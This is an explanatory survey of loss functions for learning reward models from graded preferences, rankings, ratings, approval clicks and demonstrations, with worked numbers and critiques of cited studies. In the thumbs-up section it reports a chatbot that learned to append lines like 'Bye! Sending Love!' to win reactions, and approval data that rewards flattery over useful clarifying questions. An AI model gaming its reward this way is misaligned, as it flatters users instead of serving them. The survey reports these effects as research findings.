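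*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a different problem with strong preferences. The researchers calculated the strength of each preference instead of asking raters for it. On the strongest pairs, the training loss fell quickly while the validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. Adding a margin alone helped only a little, since the differences between these answers were already large. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss, and combining them with a margin worked especially well.

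### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Afsharrad and colleagues object that these losses don't model how a person decides between "slightly better" and "better". The formulas provide no basis for choosing a margin of 3 over 2, and a new grading scale needs a new set of margins.

They propose ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that the rater perceives the gap between two answers with some random error and reports the category in which the perceived gap falls. Thresholds, written ζ, mark the boundaries between categories. The datasets they used, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, have seven grades, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), so there are six thresholds. If the error follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability of a grade is:

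P(grade) = σ(ζ_upper − Δ) − σ(ζ_lower − Δ)

For example, put the thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and keep the gap at 0.8. "A slightly better" covers the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, so its probability is σ(0.7) − σ(−0.3) = 0.6682 − 0.4256 = 0.243. The full set is:

| Grade | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B significantly better | below −3 | 0.022 |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 0.069 |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.123 |
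| Equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.211 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.243 |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.232 |
| A significantly better | above 3 | 0.100 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the rater gave. For "A significantly better" it is 2.305, the same as the margin loss with a margin of 3. The two losses are equal because the top category has no upper boundary, so a margin for the top grade is a threshold that the developer sets by hand.

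A margin loss never narrows the gap in favour of the preferred answer, even when the preference is mild, whereas ordinal regression pulls the gap towards the middle of the reported category. For example, if the gap is 3 and the rater says "slightly better", the gradient under ordinal regression is +0.742, so training lowers the gap towards 1. Ordinal regression also gives ties their own probability.

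Gradient descent trains the thresholds and the reward network together. If raters rarely use "significantly better", the outer thresholds move further out. In the symmetric version, "A better" and "B better" have mirror-image intervals, so there are only three thresholds to learn, rather than the six that the asymmetric version learns separately.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested an all-threshold loss, which adds a penalty for every threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. Its printed formula gives "equal" and "slightly better" the same target interval, which appears to be an indexing error. If the code has the same error, that could help explain this loss's weak results.

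Learned thresholds need regularisation because the scores and thresholds can grow together. Suppose a rater chooses "slightly better" and the score gap is 1, in the middle of that grade's interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The probability of the grade is then 0.245. Multiplying every score and threshold by 10 puts the gap at 10, in the middle of an interval from 5 to 15, and raises the probability to 0.987. The ratios between the scores and thresholds are unchanged, but the random error is now small compared with the interval.

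Afsharrad and colleagues proved that if every training pair falls inside its reported category, enlarging the scores and thresholds always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. Contradictory labels would limit this growth, but a large network may memorise its training data. In their run without regularisation, scores and thresholds kept growing. To prevent this, they add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds, which also limits the scores because the gaps between scores have to fit between the thresholds.

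The ordered scale here applies to the difference between two answers, not to each answer separately as in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*.

### How much the learned thresholds help

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models on each of the two datasets, giving six settings. They tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model gives the better answer a higher score. The table averages their published results over the six settings and counts the settings in which each loss came first:

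| Loss | RewardBench average | Settings won | RM-Bench average | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ordinal | 78.5 | 3 | 63.8 | 4 |
| Asymmetric ordinal | 75.1 | 0 | 60.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 0 | 60.7 | 1 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 0 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 2 | 62.0 | 0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 1 | 59.9 | 0 |

According to the paper, the ordinal methods "consistently match or exceed the baselines", and the symmetric version beats those baselines by 2–5% on average. That figure is roughly right for RewardBench, where the symmetric version leads the three hand-set losses by 1.7 to 4.7 points. On RM-Bench, it leads by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

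"Consistently" is harder to justify. The symmetric version won 7 of the 12 comparisons, and its average lead over the best hand-set loss in each setting, a demanding baseline, was only about 0.2 points on each benchmark. The all-threshold loss, however, came last in every HelpSteer3 setting on both benchmarks.

Each result comes from a single random seed, so chance could account for many of the differences. In a separate robustness test, the researchers randomly moved some or all of the training grades up or down by one level. Moving 75% of the grades gave a RewardBench average of 80.8, while moving all of them gave 84.6, slightly better than the 84.3 from clean grades. Extra corruption is unlikely to have improved the reward model, so the difference of almost four points may be mostly due to chance.

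Each grade in this test was equally likely to move up or down, so there was no systematic bias for the thresholds to absorb, although the researchers attribute the stable results to this. The changes also never turned a preference for A into a preference for B. Replacing grades with completely random ones did more damage, lowering the RewardBench average to 80.4 with a quarter of the grades replaced and 75.7 with half.

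The main benchmark tables don't include the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so readers can't tell from them how much the grades themselves contribute. Afsharrad and colleagues did compare the plain loss with symmetric ordinal regression in one setting. On RewardBench, the model trained with the plain loss ordered 433 pairs wrongly, and the one trained with ordinal regression ordered 282 wrongly, 35% fewer. This is the best evidence in the paper that grades can improve a reward model, although it too comes from one run of each method.

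They also report that the average error margin was 87% lower for the ordinal model than for the plain model, at 0.501 instead of 3.827. The error margin is how much higher a reward model scored the worse answer when it got a pair wrong. They conclude that the ordinal model's mistakes are less severe, but the two models' scores may be on different scales. Dividing all of the plain model's scores by 7.6 would produce the same reduction without changing the order of any pair. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while the plain model had error margins as large as 20. A fairer test would compare the error margins after dividing them by each model's typical score gap between answers.

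Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this problem, the Pearson Distance Correlation. It is the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, so multiplying every predicted score by the same positive number doesn't change it. But calculating it requires known true scores, so researchers can only approximate it outside simulations.

The ordinal model can also predict the grade itself. On the HelpSteer2 test set, it predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. The paper's headline figure of about 85% within one level comes from HelpSteer3 validation data. The researchers also fitted thresholds to three reward models already trained with the hand-set losses. The best of these came within one level for 48.7% of pairs. But two of them predicted the exact grade less often than random guessing among the seven grades would,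 so they were weak baselines.

### From pairs to rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to a ranking by treating it as a series of choices. The person picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. As in Bradley-Terry, each answer has a weight of exp(score), and its chance of being picked next is its weight divided by the total weight of the answers not yet picked.

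Suppose C has a score of 0, alongside 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The weights are 3.320, 1.492 and 1. The probability of ranking them A, B, C is:

P(A, B, C) = 3.320 / (3.320 + 1.492 + 1) × 1.492 / (1.492 + 1) = 0.571 × 0.599 = 0.342

After two choices only C is left, so its place is certain. For K answers the general formula, with r₁ as the score of the top answer, is:

P(ranking) = ∏ₖ exp(rₖ) / (exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K))

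The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, or 1.073 in the example. If the person names only the best answer, the loss uses just the first factor, 0.571. With two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so rankings don't determine the absolute level of the scores either.

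The model also assumes that the odds between two answers don't depend on what else is available, a property that *Follow the Winners* (2026) calls independence of irrelevant alternatives. This assumption can fail when some answers are nearly identical. If C were a copy of A with the same score, the model's probability that B comes first would fall from 0.310 with only A and B available to 0.183 with C added. But a person who prefers B to A would presumably still prefer B when offered two copies of A. Answers from the same language model can be very similar, so this could happen in practice.

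### Why a ranking is not a set of separate comparisons

A simpler way to use a ranking is to split it into pairs and train on each with the Bradley-Terry loss. The ranking A, B, C becomes A over B, A over C and B over C. Multiplying the probabilities of these three preferences gives 0.6900 × 0.7685 × 0.5987 = 0.317, which is lower than the Plackett-Luce figure of 0.342.

The product is lower partly because it treats the three comparisons as separate, which allows cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, and at these scores their combined probability is 0.19. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so once it places A above B and B above C, the label "A over C" adds no information.

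A single mistake by the rater can also affect several pairs. If someone misreads C and puts it first, both pairs that contain C will be wrong. The problem is worse with longer rankings. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking of nine answers as eight choices, but splitting the ranking produces 36 pairs, and one misplaced answer can affect eight of them. Treating the 36 labels as independent greatly overstates the amount of evidence.

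For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers asked people to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that when the researchers shuffled all the pairs from these rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the network on the same text eight times. Llama 2's developers, who collected separate pairs, trained for only one pass because longer training could lead to overfitting.

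The InstructGPT researchers fixed the problem by keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same training batch and averaging their losses. Each answer then contributed to only one update per pass, although the labels were still dependent. Keeping the pairs together also took much less computation, because the network could score each of the nine answers once instead of computing 72 scores across 36 pairs. The Plackett-Luce loss also requires the whole ranking in one batch, since its formula compares each answer with all those ranked below it.

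For the ranking A, B, C, the Plackett-Luce gradient raises A's score by 0.429 and B's by 0.145 and lowers C's by 0.573. Adding the gradients of the three pairs raises A's score by 0.542 and B's by 0.091 and lowers C's by 0.633. In this example, splitting the ranking into pairs therefore moves the top and bottom answers more and the middle answer less. Averaging the pair losses would make all three updates smaller but keep their proportions.

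### Rankings from a vision-language model

Ranking many similar items is tiring for people, but a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can rank several images in one query. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to train a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The model ranked three, four or five camera images by how close the robot was to completing the task. The researchers trained reward models on these rankings, using either the Plackett-Luce loss on each full ranking or the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs it was split into.

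They also tested two methods that show the model two images at a time. One asks directly for a preference. The other, an earlier method called RL-VLM-F, first asks for a written analysis and so needs two queries per pair. Each training run had 182 rounds of feedback, with four groups or pairs of images per round. The study reports how often the final policy completed the task, averaged over five runs, and gives no returns:

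| Feedback and loss | Queries per run | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 3, Plackett-Luce | about 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rank 4, Plackett-Luce | about 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rank 5, Plackett-Luce | about 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rank 3, split into pairs | about 728 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rank 4, split into pairs | about 728 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rank 5, split into pairs | about 728 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
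| Single pairs | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Single pairs with analysis | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| True reward | none | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Katkuri and colleagues reasonably conclude that rankings are competitive with pairs. They emphasise that at least one ranking length did well on each task, but the best length varied, and choosing it after seeing the results gives rankings three chances to beat each pairwise method. Success rates also varied widely between runs. On the door task, ranking four images with Plackett-Luce produced rates from 0% to 100%.

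The two ways of using a ranking differed most clearly on the button task with five images, where Plackett-Luce reached 26% and split pairs reached 7%. The p-value was 0.045 before correcting for multiple comparisons and 0.405 after, so the study doesn't establish an advantage for either loss. The paper cites proofs that Plackett-Luce uses data more efficiently than split pairs in the long run, but it also cites work in which a splitting method did better in practice.

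More labels didn't reliably produce better policies either. Ranking five images four times per round gives 40 implied pairs, compared with four from the direct pairwise method. On the drawer task, both the rankings split into pairs and the direct pairwise method reached 89%. The implied pairs were probably much less useful than independent ones, although five runs are too few to measure the difference.

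Rankings could still save money if each one replaced several queries. The researchers tested this on the drawer task with one ranking of three images per round, for a total of 182 queries. Plackett-Luce succeeded 49% of the time and splitting the rankings into pairs succeeded 55% of the time, but both failed completely in at least one run. Choosing more varied images made a much larger difference. Over three runs with the same small number of queries, Plackett-Luce succeeded 27% of the time with randomly chosen images and 93% with images from different stages of the task.

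### Ranking the comparisons themselves

A ranking of answers gives their order but not the distances between them. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, learns about these distances by ranking comparisons instead of answers, using the Plackett-Luce model. It can rank the comparisons by any available sign of how strong each preference is, such as response time, because people often decide faster when their preference is strong.

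Suppose someone picks A over B in 1.2 seconds and B over C in 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank ranks the faster decision first, the slower one second and a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 last. Each comparison's score is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's, here 0.8 for A over B and 0.4 for B over C. The probability of this ranking is 0.4718 × 0.5987 = 0.282. If the two gaps were swapped, it would be 0.218, so training favours larger gaps for faster decisions. The dummy item makes training favour positive gaps as well. With only one comparison, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss.

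Some people are faster than others, so ResponseRank compares response times only within a group, such as one person's decisions. It uses only the order of the times, so a single very slow decision has limited influence. In simulations with known scores, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data to match the plain Bradley-Terry model. A control with shuffled response times indicated that the gain came from the information in the times. However, the simulated times followed models of human choice, and real times may be less informative if people pause for reasons unrelated to their preferences.

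## Ratings, scores and approval labels

A rater scores each item on its own. If two answers each get 2 out of 10, the developer learns that both are poor, which a comparison between them could not show. But the developer has to decide whether the loss function treats ratings as quantities to predict, categories, or positions in an order.

### Predicting the number

Regression treats the rating y as a quantity and penalises the squared distance between it and the score r:

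loss = (r − y)²

In the running example, a person rates A at 8 and B at 6, while the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The squared-error losses are 46.24 and 31.36. The derivative for each score is twice the error, −13.6 for A and −11.2 for B, so gradient descent raises both scores. A comparison would have raised A's score and lowered B's. If three people rate the same answer 8, 8 and 5, the loss is lowest when the model's score is their average, 7.

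This loss assumes that people report the true score plus a normally distributed error, whose spread is typically the same across the scale. It also assumes that the steps of the scale are equal. Raters may save 10 for exceptional answers, which makes the step from 9 to 10 much larger than the step from 5 to 6, but regression counts each as one point.

One advantage of regression is that its scores can be compared across prompts. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Its predictions typically stayed within that range, so a 3 meant "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt. The scores of their best Bradley-Terry model ran from −33.50 to 2.65 and could be interpreted only by comparing them with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The researchers therefore recommend regression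 models for filtering training data, where a developer may want to discard every answer below a fixed score.

### Sorting behaviour into levels

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the order of ratings such as "bad", "ok" and "good" by giving each level an interval of returns. An ordinary classifier that treated the levels as unrelated categories would count mistaking "bad" for "good" as no worse than mistaking "ok" for "good". The paper's method adds up the predicted rewards in each rated segment and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then places boundaries between the levels so that each interval contains as many segments as the person put in that level.

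For example, suppose a person rates ten segments and calls five bad, three ok and two good. The rescaled returns, in order, are 0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 1. The boundary between "bad" and "ok" goes halfway between the fifth and sixth returns, at 0.40. The boundary between "ok" and "good" goes halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.70. With R as the rescaled return and Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ as the boundaries of level i, the probability of that level is:

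P(i) = exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁))

The product in the exponent is negative only for the level whose interval contains R, so that level gets the highest probability. The constant k represents how reliable the ratings are. With k = 10, a segment with a return of 0.55 has a probability of 0.20 of being called bad, 0.57 ok and 0.23 good. If the person called it ok, the loss is −log 0.57 = 0.56.

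This method sets the width of each level by how often the rater uses it, rather than assuming equal steps, so a rater who rarely says "good" gets a narrow interval at the top.

The probability of a level at either end of the scale does not peak at the centre of its interval, because the R² terms in the formula cancel. In the example, the probability of "good" is 0.70 at the centre of its interval and 0.86 at a return of 1. The probability of "ok" does peak close to the centre of its interval, as White and colleagues state for all levels. Training therefore pulls segments rated "ok" towards the middle of their interval and pushes the best-rated ones towards the top of the scale.

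The rescaling also discards information. Adding the same amount to the reward of every step leaves the rescaled returns of equally long segments unchanged, and so does doubling every reward. So even though the person gives an absolute judgement, the learned reward has no fixed level, just like a reward learned from comparisons.

The number of rating levels affects the results. One of the researchers rated clips of a simulated running robot on scales with two to eight levels, with three training runs for each. Scales with three to seven levels worked better than those with two or eight. When a program gave the ratings, extra levels helped on one walking task and hurt on another. Ratings were faster to give than pairwise preferences in the same study, at about 14 a minute compared with 9. As the policy improves, however, most clips may fall into the same few levels, and the method doesn't try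 to distinguish between clips with the same rating.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that removes the boundaries. R4 picks one segment from each level, ranks the segments by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each segment's rank and its level. Suppose segments from levels 1, 2 and 0 get ranks 0, 2 and 1. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the loss is their mean, 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump when two returns cross, so R4 uses a smoothed version that gradient descent can work with. The loss uses only the order of the levels and lets segments within a level have different predicted returns.

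The researchers proved that, with error-free ratings, this loss is lowest for exactly those rewards that put the levels in the right order. They also tested it with eight people, who rated 100 segments in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. Participants chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 levels. In both tasks, R4 led to faster learning and higher returns than White and colleagues' loss. Each reward model learned from one person's ratings, so the study didn't test what happens when raters with different scales train the same model.

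### Ordered levels and an expected score

Ordinal regression can place its thresholds along the score of one answer instead of the gap between two. With four levels there are three thresholds ζ, and the model predicts whether the rating will be above each one:

P(level above k) = σ(r − ζₖ)

Put the thresholds at −1, 0.8 and 2.6. With a score of 1.2, A has a probability of 0.90 of being above level 1, 0.60 of being above level 2 and 0.20 of being above level 3. Subtracting each from the one before gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20 for the four levels. To obtain a reward, the developer can take the average level that these probabilities predict:

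expected score = 1 + Σₖ P(level above k)

This is 2.70 for A and 2.30 for B.

The thresholds can move during training, so the loss doesn't require equal steps between levels, but the expected score treats the steps as equal. An answer certain to reach level 3 and one equally likely to reach level 2 or level 4 both get an expected score of 3. A developer who considers level 1 disastrous could value the levels at −5, 2, 3 and 4 instead. The gap between A and B would then grow from 0.4 to 1.0, because B is twice as likely as A to be at level 1.

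*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to people who had never been asked for a rating. The researchers took real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a large public collection, and used a language model to sort users' replies to each answer into explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral replies and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4. The loss is the sum of three yes-or-no losses, one for each threshold. If A's label is level 3, the loss is −log 0.90 − log 0.60 − log 0.80 = 0.84.

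Few replies contained usable feedback. In a sample of 10,000, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. To find more positive examples, the researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as engagement, although a user may also ask one because the answer was unclear. They also relabelled neutral replies as positive when a similar reply within two turns was positive, which added about 12,310 examples. They checked 20 examples, and 18 supported this rule. The final dataset had 186,000 labels.

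Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had the language model look for such complaints, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. With these corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5% without them. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

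The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0 on RewardBench, below seven of the eight established reward models in the comparison. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7, compared with 62.8 for the best of the others. The reward models started from different language models, so the results don't isolate the effect of the labels. In a more controlled test with the same amount of data, labels from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

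### Thumbs up or down

A thumbs up or thumbs down rating has only two levels, so ordinal regression needs one threshold. If the threshold is 0, the probability of a thumbs up is σ(r), and the loss is the same as for Sun and colleagues' classifier, except that the label records approval instead of a win. A's score of 1.2 gives a probability of 0.77. Two levels require no assumption about the spacing between steps, but a single label can't distinguish an adequate answer from an excellent one. The model can only learn that difference from how often people approve of similar answers.

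Real approval data is also usually incomplete, because most people don't click anything. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on heart-shaped "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot. They labelled a reaction 1 and the absence of a reaction 0, so a satisfied user who didn't react counted the same as a disappointed one. About 0.1% of messages received a reaction. The researchers raised that share to 10% in the training data, which also raises the predicted probabilities. If they sampled at random from the messages with reactions and from those without, a predicted 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%, though the order of the answers stays the same.

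Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score closely predicted changes in the rate of Love reactions, with a correlation of 0.95. When the researchers gave this score a substantial weight in training, the rate rose by 28% in a live test, but the model also learned to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar problems with thumbs-up labels in another deployed chat system. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and waited instead for the final answer, so the reward model scored long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Approval rates differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict the label from the activity rather than the quality of the answer. The developers did not use these scores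 directly in reinforcement learning, but kept them as an extra signal for choosing among finished answers.

### Two raters with different habits

Suppose a strict and a generous rater both think that A is better than B:

| | Strict rater | Generous rater |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 |

If both people rate both answers, regression learns averages of 7 for A and 5.5 for B, which is the right order. But developers often give each answer to only one or a few raters. If the strict rater sees only A and the generous rater sees only B, regression learns 5 for A and 8 for B. A milder imbalance can also reverse the order. If the generous rater scores 20% of the answers similar to A and 80% of those similar to B, and the strict rater scores the rest, the averages are 5.8 and 7. Collecting more data in the same way would only reinforce the wrong order. Either rater would have put A first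 in a direct comparison.

The reward model's input doesn't include who gave a rating, but the model can learn from features that correlate with the rater. If a strict programmer rates all the coding answers, the model learns to give coding answers low scores.

Subtracting each rater's average only partly corrects for differences between raters. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) points out that two raters with the same ranking and the same average can still disagree about which answers pass a fixed cut-off. For example, if one rates three answers 4, 5 and 6 and the other rates them 2, 5 and 8, only the second puts an answer above 7. Also dividing by each rater's spread would make these two agree, but it could create new errors if they had seen different answers. A rater who received only bad answers would look strict, and the correction would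 raise all of their ratings.

Some raters also avoid the ends of the scale. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), which analyses ratings of how severe a safety violation is, recommends checking for this habit and encouraging raters to use the full range. Another remedy is an ordinal model in which all raters share one score for each answer, but each rater has separate thresholds for converting that score into a rating. A strict rater's threshold for an 8 would then be higher than a generous rater's. Fitting these thresholds requires enough ratings from each person.

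Ratings can contain useful information beyond the order in which each person ranked the items, even when nothing is known about how raters distort the scale. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) presents methods that use the numbers in this situation and are guaranteed to outperform any method that uses only the rankings. People often deal with distorted ratings by keeping only the rankings, which discards this extra information. A plain average of the ratings is also a poor way to extract it.

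### When approval follows improvement

One person's standards can also change as the agent learns. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. After each step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad, acceptable or good, depending on the group, and in the third round the dog always took an acceptable but indirect route.

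The first step of the third round was the same for everyone. Workers who had watched a bad dog gave that step an average of +9.8, those who had watched an acceptable dog gave it −18.3, and those who had watched a good dog gave it −10.8. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but both differed from the first.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge an action by its advantage over the agent's current policy π:

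advantage(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π and V^π are like Q* and V* in the regret model, except that the agent follows its current policy instead of the best one. Suppose the bad, acceptable and good routes are worth 2, 5 and 8. Someone used to a dog that takes the bad route would then give the acceptable route +3, and someone used to a dog that takes the good route would give it −3. A dog that has mastered the good route would get 0 for taking it, because that is no improvement on its usual behavior. A regression model trained on these labels would score an early, mediocre attempt above a later, perfect one.

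The experiment shows that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but the feedback doesn't fit this formula exactly. A dog that repeats its acceptable route has an advantage of 0, yet the workers gave it feedback of −18.3. They may have compared the dog both with its past behaviour and with the task they had been told to teach.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts this policy-dependent view with the one behind TAMER, the Tetris method. TAMER fits people's feedback with a squared-error loss and assumes the same action deserves the same feedback at any time. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER can unlearn a behaviour when a trainer gradually stops praising it. Their algorithm, COACH, has no reward model. It treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage and uses it directly to make the action more or less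 likely.

Users of a chatbot may also judge its answers against what they have come to expect, though the dog experiment can't show how strongly. A developer who wants ratings of absolute quality can show raters old and new behaviour in random order, so that they don't watch the agent improve. R4 instead adapts the rating scale as the agent improves, merging the lowest levels and adding new ones at the top.

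### Whether to turn scores into pairs

Strict raters, hard prompts and changing standards can shift every rating in a group by the same amount. Subtracting one rating from another in the same group removes this shift. For example, if two answers to one prompt are rated 9 and 7, and two answers to another are rated 4 and 2, the difference is 2 for both prompts.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analysed when this subtraction helps. They compare value regression, which fits each rating, with value-difference regression, which fits the difference between two ratings for the same prompt:

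Value regression: loss = (r_A − y_A)² + (r_B − y_B)²

Value-difference regression: loss = ((r_A − r_B) − (y_A − y_B))²

Both losses use the numerical ratings, whereas converting them to Bradley-Terry labels would record only which answer in each pair was rated higher. When the second loss covers all pairs for a prompt, it is equivalent to subtracting the prompt's average rating from each rating and its average score from each score. Ratings of 9 and 7 become +1 and −1, and so do ratings of 4 and 2.

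The analysis assumes that an answer's reward is the sum of two parts, one that the model can learn and one that depends only on the prompt and may be too irregular for the model to represent. For example, take a reward model whose only input is whether an answer is complete. On a prompt with generous ratings, one complete answer gets 9 and three incomplete ones get 7 each. On a prompt with harsh ratings, three complete answers get 4 each and one incomplete answer gets 2. Completeness adds two points on both prompts, but value regression averages across them and learns 5.25 for complete answers and 5.75 for incomplete ones. Value-difference regression learns the correct gap of 2.

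Lee and colleagues proved error bounds for both methods. With a finite set of candidate reward functions, only the bound for value regression includes an error from the prompt's part that more data doesn't remove. They also constructed a case where value regression fails while value-difference regression becomes almost certain to pick the best answers as the number of prompts grows.

For linear models, neither method is always better, because subtraction can remove useful evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the reward is θ for ordinary answers and 2θ for a rare kind, where θ is the unknown number to learn. Every rating of an ordinary answer is an estimate of θ, but the rewards of two ordinary answers differ by zero whatever θ is. If 2% of answers are rare, only about 4% of pairs provide any information about θ. Value-difference regression then has a higher variance, so its estimate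 depends more on the particular sample. Subtraction is therefore worthwhile when the error from prompts is larger than the extra variance.

The researchers found this trade-off in simulations with 200 prompts and eight rated answers each. Without any prompt-specific shift, value regression did better in every setting where informative pairs existed. As the shift grew, value-difference regression overtook it. They then trained linear models on the internal representations of 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 real prompts, using ratings from existing reward models. Value-difference regression chose significantly better answers when each training prompt had at least 64 rated answers. With 512 rated answers per prompt, its shortfall from the best available answer was 10% to 24% smaller than that of value regression.

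Programs can easily rate 64 answers to a prompt, but people usually rate only a few, so this experiment is less informative about human ratings. The theory also doesn't cover the Bradley-Terry loss. A model trained on differences is as unsuitable for filtering answers by absolute quality as a Bradley-Terry model is.

### The same answers, rated and compared

Most datasets contain either ratings or preferences, which makes it hard to tell whether the format or the data explains a difference in results. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4, then indicated which of the two they preferred and how strongly. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed or had no overall preference, leaving 7,118 pairs in the final preference dataset.

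Annotators' preferences between two answers correlated closely (0.90) with the difference in the answers' helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Pairs made by subtracting ratings would miss these preferences. In the researchers' early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on such pairs performed worse than those trained on preferences that people had given directly.

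They trained each type of reward model from the same language model and tested it on RewardBench:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model differed by only 0.3 points, or about nine of the benchmark's 2,985 tasks if every task counted equally. The scaled loss, which gives strong preferences more weight, explains most of the Bradley-Terry model's success, since the plain loss did clearly worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that using all the information in the annotations matters more than the choice between ratings and preferences.

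Training in sequence gave the best result, but only with the scaled loss. With the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the model did slightly worse than with regression alone. The researchers then moved the network's weights further in the direction the scaled stage had changed them, which raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard in October 2024. The combined model had also learned from two sets of labels instead of one, so part of its advantage may come from the extra information rather than the order of the stages.

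A more recent test found even smaller differences between losses. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) trained the same small network with six losses on nine datasets to pick the answer closest to what a particular user would have written. The losses included squared error, Bradley-Terry and several for whole rankings. Squared error did best on one dataset, pairwise losses on four, and ranking losses on the other four. Scores measured how much the chosen text overlapped with the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best and worst losses never scored more than 0.012 apart.

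The training targets were these overlap scores rather than human ratings, so the experiment had no strict or generous raters. Each result came from a single run. Before applying the squared-error loss, the researchers rescaled the targets for each prompt to have a mean of zero and the same spread. This removed differences in level between prompts, much as value-difference regression does, and may partly explain why squared error and the pairwise losses performed so similarly.

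## Demonstrations, corrections and stop signals

People can give feedback by rating or comparing behaviour they have watched. They can also teach by acting, for example by showing a robot how to load a dishwasher, pushing its arm away from a vase or switching it off. These actions come without a score or verdict, so the developer has to work out what each one implies about the reward.

### Feedback as a choice among options

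Reward-rational choice, the framework that Jeon and colleagues proposed, treats each of these actions as a choice. The developer specifies an option set, which is everything the person could have done, and a grounding, which is a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is necessary because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a push or the press of a button. If C is the option set and ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, the probability of choosing c is:

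P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summed over every c′ in C

| Feedback | Option set | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | The clips themselves |
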